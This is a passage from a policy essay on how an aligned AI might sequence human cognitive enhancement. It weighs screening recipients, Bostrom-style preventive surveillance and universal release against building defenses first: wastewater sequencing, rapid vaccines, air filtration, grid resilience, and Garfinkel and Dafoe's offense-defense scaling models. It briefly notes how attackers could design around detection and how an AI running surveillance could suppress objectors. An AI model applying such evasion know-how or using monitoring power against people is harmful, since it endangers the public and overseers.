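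If an AI is already aligned, this plan loses its purpose, but there is still a case for selecting people carefully. Screening lets too many destructive people through when the AI applies it to everyone, but it works far better on a small group. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a random group of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one. A test that catches 99 percent of them lowers that chance to about one in 10,000. The real risk would be higher, because destructive people would have a strong reason to apply and to appear altruistic, but the AI could watch 10,000 people closely and stop if something went wrong.

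In a small group, ambition is a greater danger than a wish to end civilization because it is far more common. Yudkowsky and Soares call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an essay on the benefits of amplifying human intelligence, Benson-Tilsen describes two ways restricted access could go wrong. A minority whose morals differ from everyone else's might capture the technology and use it to get around society's rules, or the people who already have it might drift away from those rules. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that a large early group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and fail to check one another, while the public trusts them too much. Slow enhancement makes such problems easier to notice, but doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the group could correct them.

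Benson-Tilsen expects conflict if an inventor refuses to share enhancement, and that same conflict is a large part of why selecting recipients would be unworkable. The case for open access is stronger if enhancement comes through reproductive genetics. Parents already use embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease, so society has a legitimate interest in equal access once the expensive early development is over.

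These reasons are weaker against a short head start than against a permanent privilege. People accept that soldiers and nurses get a scarce vaccine first if they can see why and expect their own turn to come. The argument from reproductive genetics doesn't apply to a drug for adults that only the AI knows how to make. But the AI would still have to say who was chosen, for what work, and when everyone else could expect the same. On these terms, a head start would be hard to justify for a group chosen simply for its good character, but easy to justify for people chosen to protect the public.

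The vetting of laboratory staff suggests how such a scheme might leak. Since the 2001 anthrax attacks, US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to vet employees who will have access to them. Bostrom sees two gaps. Without global coordination, a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and the controls focus on biological samples although information increasingly matters more. An enhancement method would also be information, and a single member of the chosen group might leak it.

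### Monitoring first

Bostrom's own remedy for weapons that individuals could use is "preventive policing", a state's capacity to intercept, with extremely high reliability, anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He considers it the only general remedy because each alternative depends on some lucky feature of the weapon. Secrecy and controls on materials would both fail against the easy nukes of his thought experiment. Threatening punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and improving motives fails if a single remaining attacker is enough. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure. Monitoring acts on the attacker rather than the weapon, so it could stop an attack that nobody had foreseen.

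Bostrom illustrates the idea with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions and upload continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious video to an officer in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and officers are closely supervised themselves. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global GDP. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money at that price by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

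Telling a plot from everything else people do is harder than installing the cameras. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officers would have 80,000 false alarms to check. Bostrom says that success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from permitted activity. An enhanced attacker might need less time, do more of the work mentally, and disguise the rest as legitimate research. A system that reliably stops today's plotters might therefore fail against enhanced ones, as might any other defense that people build before enhancement and rely on afterwards.

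Monitoring would also have to be nearly universal. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with strong global governance. He thinks the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities well enough for science to continue safely.

The loss of liberty would be enormous, as Bostrom acknowledges. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Even under a decent government, people might become blandly conventional if they thought everything they said was recorded. He thinks that after an attacker had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably be frightened enough to support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.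 With 8,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

One compromise is to build the system and leave it mostly switched off until a specific danger appears. Governments would have to build it in advance, because construction could take many years and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom calls a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", since an oppressive government would only have to switch it on. He suggests reducing this risk with "structured transparency", under which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a given decision. A milder version would make only people on a list of special concern wear the tags. That would restrict everyone else far less, but it would miss attackers whom nobody had thought to list.

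Rakić and Ćirković doubt that survival justifies even well-run surveillance. They agree that preventing individuals from causing a catastrophe seems to require much more of it, but they consider the loss of freedom itself to some degree an existential harm. They also fear that better technology could make a future totalitarian state much more stable than past ones. They propose voluntary moral enhancement as a way to avoid both extinction and tyranny, though it would do little about the few people who refused it.

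Persson and Savulescu have imagined an even more intimate form of monitoring, a computer called the "God Machine" that predicts people's decisions and stops them from deciding to commit atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies its restrictions. Rakić and Ćirković think "police machine" would be a better name, and ask who would control it and decide which thoughts it blocks.

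An aligned AI seems a good answer to that question, because it would not take bribes or use the recordings against political opponents. But people might be unable to confirm that it was aligned, and accepting the system would give the AI the means to suppress anyone who later objected. An air filter keeps cleaning the air whatever its installer's motives, which is a strong reason to prefer physical protection to surveillance wherever physical protection is good enough.

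### Everyone at once

The remaining order is to make enhancement available to everyone immediately, without waiting for better motives, trusted recipients, monitoring or defenses. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen begins the case for it with the "reversal test", which Bostrom introduced for judging whether people oppose a change only because they are used to things as they are. Benson-Tilsen, who is writing about the danger from AI, argues that making humanity less intelligent would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the best one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. Benson-Tilsen adds that this argument isn't really a proof.

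The test gives a less clear answer for attacks by individuals. If everyone lost 30 IQ points, the expected number of people able and willing to carry out the attack that takes an IQ of 145 would fall from 11 to about 0.002. Medicine, policing and public health would suffer badly, and most people would rightly refuse the trade. But we can conclude that the risk of mass attack would also rise only if we already assume that the lost defenders matter more than the lost attackers, which is the point in dispute.

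*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists another reply, without Benson-Tilsen necessarily endorsing it. Laws, habits and institutions have adapted to people as they are now. The present level of intelligence might therefore be the safest for now, even though nothing about it is special, because a rapid change would disrupt whatever ability society has to regulate dangerous technology. This argument supports gradual enhancement more than delay. If institutions can learn to deal with enhanced people only by having some around, a long delay followed by a sudden release could be the worst choice.

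Strong moral majorities usually restrain people who violate their norms. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen also argues that a technology that only a few people have can weaken this restraint, but one that helps everybody solve their problems also helps the majority enforce its norms. If one person in a million is destructive, wide access enhances 999,999 other people for every potential attacker. Fenton, drawing on the philosopher Allen Buchanan, adds that one person's cognitive enhancement can be worth more when other people have it too. The cures lost to delay also count in favor of this order.

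The majority's advantage is most convincing when offenders act repeatedly and in view of others. A fraudster's victims complain, and investigators can learn from one fraud how to stop the next. But when someone secretly prepares a single catastrophic attack, there are no earlier attacks to learn from. The other 999,999 people then benefit from their numbers only if some of them notice in time or have already built something that limits the damage.

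What the majority does with its new ability also matters. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a commenter who supposed his own IQ to be 145 observed that almost none of the millions of people with higher scores were working to reduce AI risk. He inferred that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen was wary of drawing much from anecdotes about people's own IQs, but agreed that the question is important. If the commenter is right, an enhanced public might produce many excellent engineers but very little protection unless someone organized and paid for it.

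Benson-Tilsen doubts the sincerity of some people who expect enhancement to backfire. If society reliably turned cleverness to bad ends, they should be working to find out why and fix it, but few of them are. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that humanity as a whole would misuse its intelligence. Defense-first sequencing rests on the much smaller claim that a few thousand people could remain dangerous even if society were basically healthy and nearly everyone used enhancement well.

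### Which orders fit with defense-first

People could do much of what the rivals recommend while they wait for defenses. The AI could work on moral enhancement and offer it to volunteers without delaying the production of air filters or the construction of vaccine factories. A more cooperative public might also be more willing to pay for protection. The approaches conflict only if someone insists that cognitive enhancement must wait for moral enhancement even after the defenses are ready, or, as Persson and Savulescu came to argue in 2011, that cognitive enhancement should proceed now because research on moral enhancement needs it.

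Choosing who is enhanced fits defense-first sequencing if the AI picks people who will build the defenses, as in institutions-first enhancement. If it picked them only for their goodness, enhancing them would create the same risks of leakage and resentment and might not protect anyone.

Limited monitoring is one form of defense. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures such as tracking key materials and equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers, and watching for disease outbreaks, and he lists better air filtration alongside them. Total surveillance, if it worked against enhanced attackers, would leave the AI little reason to make people wait for the other defenses. But people may find it intolerable, which would be a reason to rely on defenses that do not require it.

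Enhancing everyone at once is the only one of these orders that is incompatible with defense-first, because its supporters oppose making anyone wait until the defenses are built. They can still favor the same filters, vaccines and hardened power systems, and may expect a smarter public to build them sooner.

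## Which defenses hold against attackers who can invent new attacks

Defenses are worth waiting for only if they keep working after attackers become smarter too. An attack-specific defense protects against one known threat, as a vaccine does against one virus or a patch against one software flaw. An attack-independent defense works even if nobody knows what the attack will be. For example, an indoor air filter that traps fine particles will trap them whatever virus they carry.

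A rule from cryptography helps tell the two apart. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Anyone planning defenses against mass harm can apply the same test by assuming that attackers know which viruses the stockpiled vaccines cover, what the detection software looks for and how the ventilation works. If that knowledge lets them pick an attack that gets through, the defense depended on their ignorance. Enhancement will weaken such a defense, because smarter attackers can work out much of this information themselves.

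Hardly any defense holds against every new attack. Air filters work against germs that spread through indoor air, including new ones, but not against contaminated water or crop disease. "Attack-independent" therefore means independent within some class of attacks, and clever attackers will look for a class that no defense covers.

### Finding a virus that nobody is looking for

People cannot respond to an outbreak they have not noticed. Most virus tests rely on PCR, which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Because someone has to choose the stretch beforehand, PCR misses viruses that nobody has thought of and can miss familiar ones that have mutated. Untargeted or "metagenomic" sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. *Metagenomics*, by the US biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, compares this to reading a whole document,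 which is slow but turns up things the reader would otherwise have missed.

Sewage is convenient to sequence because one sample can contain traces of a million people, including those who never see a doctor. A treatment plant typically collects wastewater over 24 hours, and technicians concentrate the viruses in it. A sequencer then reads up to about a billion fragments, which software compares with known genomes. According to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026), only about one fragment in 10,000 comes from human viruses. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer pipes. A rare new virus accounts for far fewer fragments, so finding it early requires sequencing an enormous number of them.

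In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined data from four wastewater studies with infection figures for 11 viruses. They counted a virus as detected once sequencing had found 100 of its fragments. Using data from two Californian studies, they estimated that detecting a virus like the one behind COVID-19 by the time 1 percent of local people had caught it would cost $144,000 or $271,000 a year at a single site, depending on the study. Detecting it at 0.01 percent would cost $1.98 million or $7.87 million. With data from an Ohio study, the cost at 0.01 percent rose above $1 billion, which suggests that the cost depends heavily on the sewers and the laboratory's methods.

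In a city of a million people, 1 percent is 10,000 infections and 0.01 percent is 100. If infections double every five days, they take 33 days to grow from 100 to 10,000. Based on the Californian figures, a city would pay about $1.8 million to $7.6 million more a year for 33 days of extra warning.

Laboratories can save most of this money by using molecular probes that pick out the viruses on a list. In one of the Californian data sets, probes cut the yearly cost of detection at 0.01 percent from $1.98 million to $69,100. But the list covered only about 40 respiratory viruses, and Grimm and colleagues warn that probes may make the method less sensitive to unexpected ones. A health department with a small budget has good reason to buy the probes, but doing so turns an attack-independent defense into an attack-specific one.

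Sampling airplanes may be a better way to save money. Airports pool the toilet waste from many flights, and this waste never passes through miles of bacteria-lined sewer. McLaren and collaborators compared pooled waste from Boston's Logan Airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant and found that human viruses typically made up about 13 times as large a share of the airplane samples. They estimate that when one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, detecting the virus takes about $75 of sequencing per airplane sample, compared with $1,000 per sewage sample. Travelers are also a good group to watch because they carry new viruses between continents. However, the comparison covers just four days in December 2023 at one airport. An airplane sample also contains waste from far fewer people than a city's sewage, so it may miss a rare infection.

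Untargeted wastewater sequencing still covers little of the United States. CASPER, a coalition of American laboratories, runs the country's main untargeted network. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* counted twenty cities in the network in October 2025. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) reports 1,206 samples from 27 sites, which serve 13 million people in nine states, or about 4 percent of the US population. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention receives wastewater data from about 1,500 sites, but most of the data come from tests for particular pathogens.

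SecureBio (2026) reports that CASPER once detected a single measles case among more than a million people and had found measles 21 times by March 2026, though nobody knows how many cases it missed. Its fastest alert came seven days after workers collected the sample. In an outbreak that doubles every five days, infections would grow 2.6-fold in that time. SecureBio thinks it could shorten the delay to five days, or to three with heavy investment. A three-day delay would limit the growth to 1.5-fold.

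SecureBio searches the network's data for known dangerous pathogens and for fragments that show signs of genetic engineering. The second method has already found a harmless engineered virus that came from vaccine research near one of the sites. Both methods depend partly on what analysts expect to see, so an attacker who knew exactly how they worked might design around them. A more robust alarm would respond to any unfamiliar sequence that became steadily more common from week to week, because even a disguised virus must spread to cause a pandemic. That alarm would still miss infections that leave little trace in sewage, which is one reason SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in Boston, more than 16,000 of them by March 2026.

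An alarm is also useless if nobody acts on it. The Center for Health Security (2026) imagines an unfamiliar respiratory virus found in the wastewater of three large cities, with a sequence 15 percent different from any known influenza. It might be contamination or the next pandemic. The center asks who would interpret the finding, what threshold should trigger a response, and who would have the authority to act. These questions would remain even with better sequencing machines, and infections can double as many times during a week of argument as during a week of slow laboratory work.

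### Vaccines in 100 days

Once people have identified a threat, they can develop a defense against it. In 2021 the G7 countries launched the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready for large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. For comparison, Britain authorized the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome.

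A vaccine has to pass through several stages in that time. Scientists sequence the pathogen and choose which part the immune system should learn to attack. They insert the gene for that part into a carrier they have used before, called a platform. A manufacturer makes trial doses, and researchers test them in animals and then in a small number of people, mainly for safety. Larger trials show whether the vaccine prevents disease. Regulators then decide whether to approve it, and factories and health workers have to supply everyone else.

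The world tried to do this in 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus, caused an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Health authorities declared an international emergency in mid-May. The early stages of vaccine development went quickly. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI, a foundation that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases, funded three candidate vaccines within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days, and researchers gave the first volunteers a dose 80 days after the first reported case. That last interval was more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, even though developers had a head start.

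But on day 100 there was still no approved vaccine, and Cullinan's *Ebola At 100 Days* (2026) reported over 5,515 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths. The first vaccine designed for this virus entered an efficacy trial on November 30, almost 200 days after the declaration. By then the country had more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses, but evidence that the vaccine worked was still missing.

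Scientists had known about this virus for almost twenty years, and tests for it existed, but Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, finds that gaps in the diagnostic system delayed recognition of the outbreak. Nuzzo concludes that preparing for one pathogen at a time is not enough, and that a world that struggles to deploy tests for a familiar virus is unlikely to cope well with a new one. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that the virus has also changed genetically since its discovery in 2007, in ways that could make existing tests less reliable. These changes arose naturally, but someone who can design viruses could presumably make such changes on purpose to evade defenses built for a specific attack.

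The ability to make vaccines quickly is more robust than any single vaccine. The candidate now in trials uses the same platform as the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, and the same laboratories and factories could respond to a different virus next year. An attacker who knew about these facilities could still cause harm by releasing several pathogens at once, since each vaccine would need its own trials, or by choosing a pathogen that vaccines do not work against. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine for it.

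Preparations are also getting worse in some respects. Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) summarizes the mission's fifth progress report, which finds that the 100-day target is not yet achievable in many areas and that research funding has kept falling. IPPS's *Fifth Implementation Report*, the secretariat's own account, adds that the closure of major US programs disrupted work on tests, treatments and vaccines.

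### How an outbreak would unfold

Suppose an attacker infects 100 people with a new virus, infections double every five days, and health authorities notice at 10,000 infections. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 days. If the 100 Days Mission succeeds and a vaccine is ready 100 days later, infections would have time to double another 20 times. That would multiply the total about a million times, to more than 10 billion, so the virus would run out of people to infect before the vaccine arrived.

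If the authorities could slow the spread as soon as they noticed it, so that infections doubled only every 25 days, they would double just four times in the same 100 days, reaching 160,000. The table shows this and some other improvements.

| What changes | Infections when the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nearly everyone |
| Authorities notice at 100 infections instead of 10,000 | 105 million |
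| The vaccine takes 50 days instead of 100 | 10 million |
| Infections double every 25 days instead of every 5 | 160,000 |
| Slower doubling and a 50-day vaccine | 40,000 |
| All three improvements | 400 |

Slowing the spread helps most because it affects every day of the wait for a vaccine. It also makes the other two defenses less critical. A vaccine that arrives 50 days sooner reduces infections about a thousandfold when they double quickly, but only fourfold when they double slowly. Authorities cannot hand out respirators or isolate patients until they know there is an outbreak, so early detection matters more than its small effect alone in the table suggests. The totals in the table are all too low because they leave out the time it takes to give people an approved vaccine and the couple of weeks their immune systems then need to respond.

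The necessary reduction in spread may be smaller than it sounds. In the simplest model of an epidemic, each infected person infects R = 1 + 0.693 × D ÷ T others, where D is the average number of days someone is infectious and T is the doubling time in days. If both are five days, R is about 1.7. To slow the doubling time to 25 days, people would need to prevent about a third of transmissions, which would lower R to about 1.14. Preventing 41 percent would lower R to one and stop the outbreak from growing. If people stay infectious for ten days, the corresponding figures are 47 and 58 percent. Stopping the growth of a virus as contagious as measles, which spreads from each case to 12 or more others in an unprotected population, would require a reduction of more than 90 percent.

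The Bundibugyo outbreak grew far more slowly than the one in the example. Confirmed cases in the Congo rose from 5,515 on day 100 to 12,100 on November 30, doubling about every 86 days. Ebola viruses spread mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, so isolating patients and protecting nurses can stop them. Uganda confirmed cases of the same disease in May and ended its outbreak by early September, although no approved vaccine existed (Gavi, *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*, 2026). Isolation is much harder with a respiratory virus that people can pass on before they feel ill.

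### Filters, respirators and ultraviolet light

Physical barriers can slow a respiratory virus without anyone identifying it. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95 percent of particles about 0.3 micrometers across, close to the size that is hardest to catch. Some air leaks in around the edges, so US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted respirator covering the nose and mouth cuts what the wearer inhales to a tenth. This figure does not depend on the virus's genes. Even an attacker who knew the respirator's full design would still have to find a route that avoided it.

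Barriers can perform very differently in a population than in a laboratory. In a trial across 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by the economist Jason Abaluck gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. The masks were cloth and surgical ones, which leak more than respirators, and most villagers still didn't wear them. People would probably be more careful if a disease killed a large share of those it infected, but 9 percent is far below the third that the example requires.

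Equipment in buildings can protect people without their having to remember to wear it. A HEPA filter, the kind used in hospital isolation rooms and good air purifiers, removes 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometers across. Its effect on a room depends on how much air passes through it. If ventilation replaces a room's air three times an hour and a purifier adds the equivalent of six more changes, the amount of virus in the air falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 6), or a third, of what it would be without the purifier.

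Far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light at around 222 nanometers, can do far better. This light kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin and eyes. In 2022 a team led by the physicist Ewan Eadie sprayed *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Five lamps reduced the bacteria in the air by 98.4 percent. Ventilation would have needed another 184 air changes an hour to do the same. The team kept the light within US exposure guidelines for skin and expected common airborne viruses to be easier to kill than these bacteria. The effectiveness of ultraviolet light depends slightly more on the attack than a filter's does, because some microbes can survive a much larger dose than others.

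Filters and lamps would do less across a city than in a chamber, because people also infect one another at home, in cars and face to face. Suppose half of all transmission happens in buildings with good filters or lamps, and the equipment prevents 90 percent of it there. Overall transmission then falls by 45 percent. That would be enough to stop the outbreak in the example, but would only slow a virus that stayed infectious for ten days and would do little against one as contagious as measles.

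Barriers that are already running also slow the spread before anyone notices it. If infections doubled every 25 days from the start, they would take 166 days to grow from 100 to 10,000, and the authorities would have five times as long to detect them.

Respirators are still the best protection for people who have to keep working near the sick. At $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost a country $1.5 billion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on what very rapid AI progress could do to the world, warns that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth without very substantial preparations, such as stockpiles of hazmat suits. It recommends far-UVC light and stockpiled protective equipment. Some of this work has begun. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, a newsletter for biosecurity organizations,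 mentions projects on far-UVC and on glycol vapors, which can disinfect air, as well as a new $500 million fund for ending respiratory infections.

### Power, software and food

An attacker could also try to kill many people by shutting down the systems that keep them alive. Utilities can defend these systems by separating control networks from the internet, keeping the ability to run equipment by hand, and storing spare parts. Ukraine has tested running equipment by hand.

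In December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies took over the control systems and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations. Crews closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the companies could not fully use their control systems for months. A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv with new malware that could operate grid equipment directly. Operators again switched to manual control and restored power in little more than an hour.

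The second attack used a method the defenders had not seen before, but the same defense still worked because people can close a breaker by hand without understanding any software. The defense requires enough trained crews, so a utility loses it by automating its substations and dismissing those crews to save money. It also would not have helped if the attackers had destroyed the equipment.

Utilities need spare transformers to restore service quickly. The largest power transformers weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build them to order. In recent years buyers have often waited two to four years for one. A utility with a compatible spare nearby could be back in service in weeks, whatever destroyed the original.

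Keeping a network disconnected from the internet is a weaker defense than it appears. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Disconnection still makes attacks slower and more expensive, because the attacker has to find a person or device that can bring the malware inside.

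Ordinary patching repairs flaws one at a time as people find them, whereas formal verification uses a mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of flaws. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, showing that its code does exactly what its specification requires. An attacker can read both the code and the proof and still find no bug of the kinds the proof excludes, so seL4 passes Kerckhoffs's test. But the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers revealed the Spectre attacks, which measure tiny timing differences to extract secrets from many processors, even when the software is correct. An inventive attacker would look for a false assumption like this one, though the proof at least makes its assumptions easier for defenders to list in advance.

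Food reserves may be the most general defense, because they help after a crop disease, a long power cut or a collapse in trade, and nobody has to predict which will happen. They don't end the disaster, but they give people time to plant another crop or repair the grid. The world's grain stocks amount to about 30 percent of a year's consumption and are spread very unevenly across countries.

### Harms with no known protection

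Protection against some weapons may never exist, and Bostrom suspects that nuclear weapons are among them. Cities are protected from nuclear terrorism now because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce and guarded. This protection doesn't depend much on attackers' ignorance, but it would fail if someone found an easier way to make these materials.

A working defense against nuclear missiles could also make war more likely. Forethought points out that a country with truly effective missile defense could strike first without fear of retaliation, and its rivals might feel pressure to attack before the system was ready. An AI that built protections in secret, or for only one country, could create this danger even if the protections worked perfectly.

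Mirror life is a more recent worry. Proteins and DNA come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same ones. Scientists might one day build bacteria from the opposite forms. Human immune systems would have little ability to fight these bacteria, which might also have few natural predators. Vaccines and ordinary medicine might not help much, and filters would not remove the bacteria from soil. The newsletter reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association issued a joint statement in 2026 reaffirming that such organisms "should never be created", which in effect treats prevention as the only reliable defense.

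Attackers also currently have the advantage with swarms of small armed drones. Forethought notes that building and operating a swarm is much cheaper than protecting people against one. Better defenses may appear, but an AI could not honestly promise them by a particular date.

### What an AI could speed up

Forethought argues that once AI does most research, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. Much of the work on defenses would speed up. An AI could design vaccines for whole families of viruses, search sequencing data for unfamiliar patterns and plan better trials. At SecureBio, AI models have already cut the number of suspicious fragments people must review by about 80 percent. Grimm writes in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that combining sequencing with advanced AI could transform American pathogen detection within two to three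 years. Software verification would benefit even more. The proof for seL4 took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and nearly all of it was spent on reasoning.

Human trials are much harder to speed up. In an efficacy trial, researchers vaccinate some people and not others, then wait until enough of them have been exposed to the virus to reveal a difference. If few people are catching the disease, this takes a long time, however well the trial is designed. An AI might find an immune marker that reliably predicts protection, which could let regulators approve a vaccine from blood tests within weeks, but researchers would first have to confirm the marker in people. Other delays have little to do with science. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) calls for governments, funders and their partners to streamline regulatory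 approval, keep legal liability from becoming an obstacle, and plan for both while research is still under way.

Construction takes time too. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so crews fitting filters or lamps in 1,000 of them every working day would need about 24 years to finish. Starting with hospitals, schools, airports and transit would bring much of the benefit sooner. Saving another six months' supply of grain would take 25 years if the world set aside an extra 2 percent of each harvest, and setting aside much more would raise food prices for the poor.

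Forethought expects such limits to loosen eventually, because robots could build factories that make more robots, with output doubling every few years or even months. It also argues that a few slow fields would not prevent rapid progress on average. That is a sound reply to doubts about progress in general, but a wait for defenses ends only when the slowest essential one is ready, even if the AI finished designing all the others in the first month. To keep the wait short, an AI would therefore order transformers, store grain and send crews into buildings right away, since none of those jobs requires a new discovery.

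## Who gains more when attackers and defenders both become smarter

Every defense leaves some gaps. After enhancement has spread, attackers will be better at finding them and defenders will be better at closing them, but equal gains usually don't cancel out. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more in it. In its main models, growing investment helps the attacker while both sides are weak and helps the defender once both are strong.

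### Gaps first, saturation later

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with a "contest success function", F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The investment might be money, soldiers or hours of skilled work, and the success might be territory or stolen secrets. Enhancement would raise both A and D even if neither side added resources, because a smarter person achieves more in an hour of work.

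Military writers often express the offense-defense balance as a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, they call the balance 3 to 1. This assumes that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which may be false. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore use a measure that can change as the defender spends more, the "ratio-for-success":

R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) reaches a chosen level of success)

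A higher R means an easier attack. If R is 9, the defender has spent nine times what the attacker needs to spend.

A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little from the wall, because invaders will go around it. If the country doubles its spending and closes the gap, the wall becomes far more than twice as hard to overcome. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army came through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

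When both armies are very small, enlarging both favors the invader. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and has to spread its troops along the whole front, while the invader can mass its troops at a few points. As both armies grow, more invaders break through. But only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place. Once the defender can fill most of the front, the invader can no longer get the local advantage it needs to break through, which by rule of thumb is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first stage "gap exploitation" and the second "defensive saturation".

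### A hundred flaws

The same pattern appears in their model of "zero-days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. In a simplified version, a system has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, the defender finds each one with probability d, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with 100 × a × (1 − d) usable flaws.

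To compare effort, suppose each unit of effort finds one flaw, so a defender with a chance of 0.5 has used 50 units.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left for the attacker | Effort the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

These figures match the original model. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the expected number of zero-days as min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N, where N is the number of flaws. Setting N to 100, A to 100a and D to 100d reduces this to 100a(1 − d).

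If both sides improve from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker gains 16 usable flaws. If both go on to 0.9, the attacker loses those 16 and the defender is back where it started. If only the defender improved from 0.1 to 0.9, the attacker would have one usable flaw left. More generally, when both sides start with the same low chance p and improve equally, the defender ends up better off only if both finish above 1 − p. A modest enhancement of both sides could therefore make the world more dangerous even if a much larger one would make it safer.

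The starting point matters a great deal but is hard to measure. One clue is how often two parties find the same flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so repairing those flaws takes little away from attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study available to them supported this claim but did not settle it. If Rescorla was right, software was then near the top of the table, where further growth helps attackers.

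Even the bottom of the table leaves too much risk when a single flaw could lead to catastrophe. If the attacker and the defender each find 99 percent of the flaws, and their searches are independent, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of having at least one flaw to use. If they each find 99.9 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. A bank can survive a few thefts, so saturation protects it much sooner than it protects a civilization that cannot survive one successful attack.

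Smarter people would also build new things, which would have new flaws, and they might discover weaknesses in old things, such as a new way of harming the human body. If the number of flaws rises from 100 to 300 while both sides reach 0.9, the attacker has 27 usable flaws, three times as many as with 100 flaws and slightly more than at the worst point in the table. When both sides rise from 0.5 to 0.9, defenders lose all their gains if the number of flaws grows about 2.8-fold in the meantime.

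The model also overstates the attacker's chances by treating the two searches as unrelated, since attackers and defenders may notice the same flaws. In the extreme case, both sides find flaws in the same order, easiest first, so an attacker only as able as the defender would find nothing the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more in what they find than human searchers do, which would favor defense. Nobody knows whether enhanced people would think more alike than people do now. If their ideas varied more, attackers would more often find flaws that defenders had missed.

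### When saturation is possible

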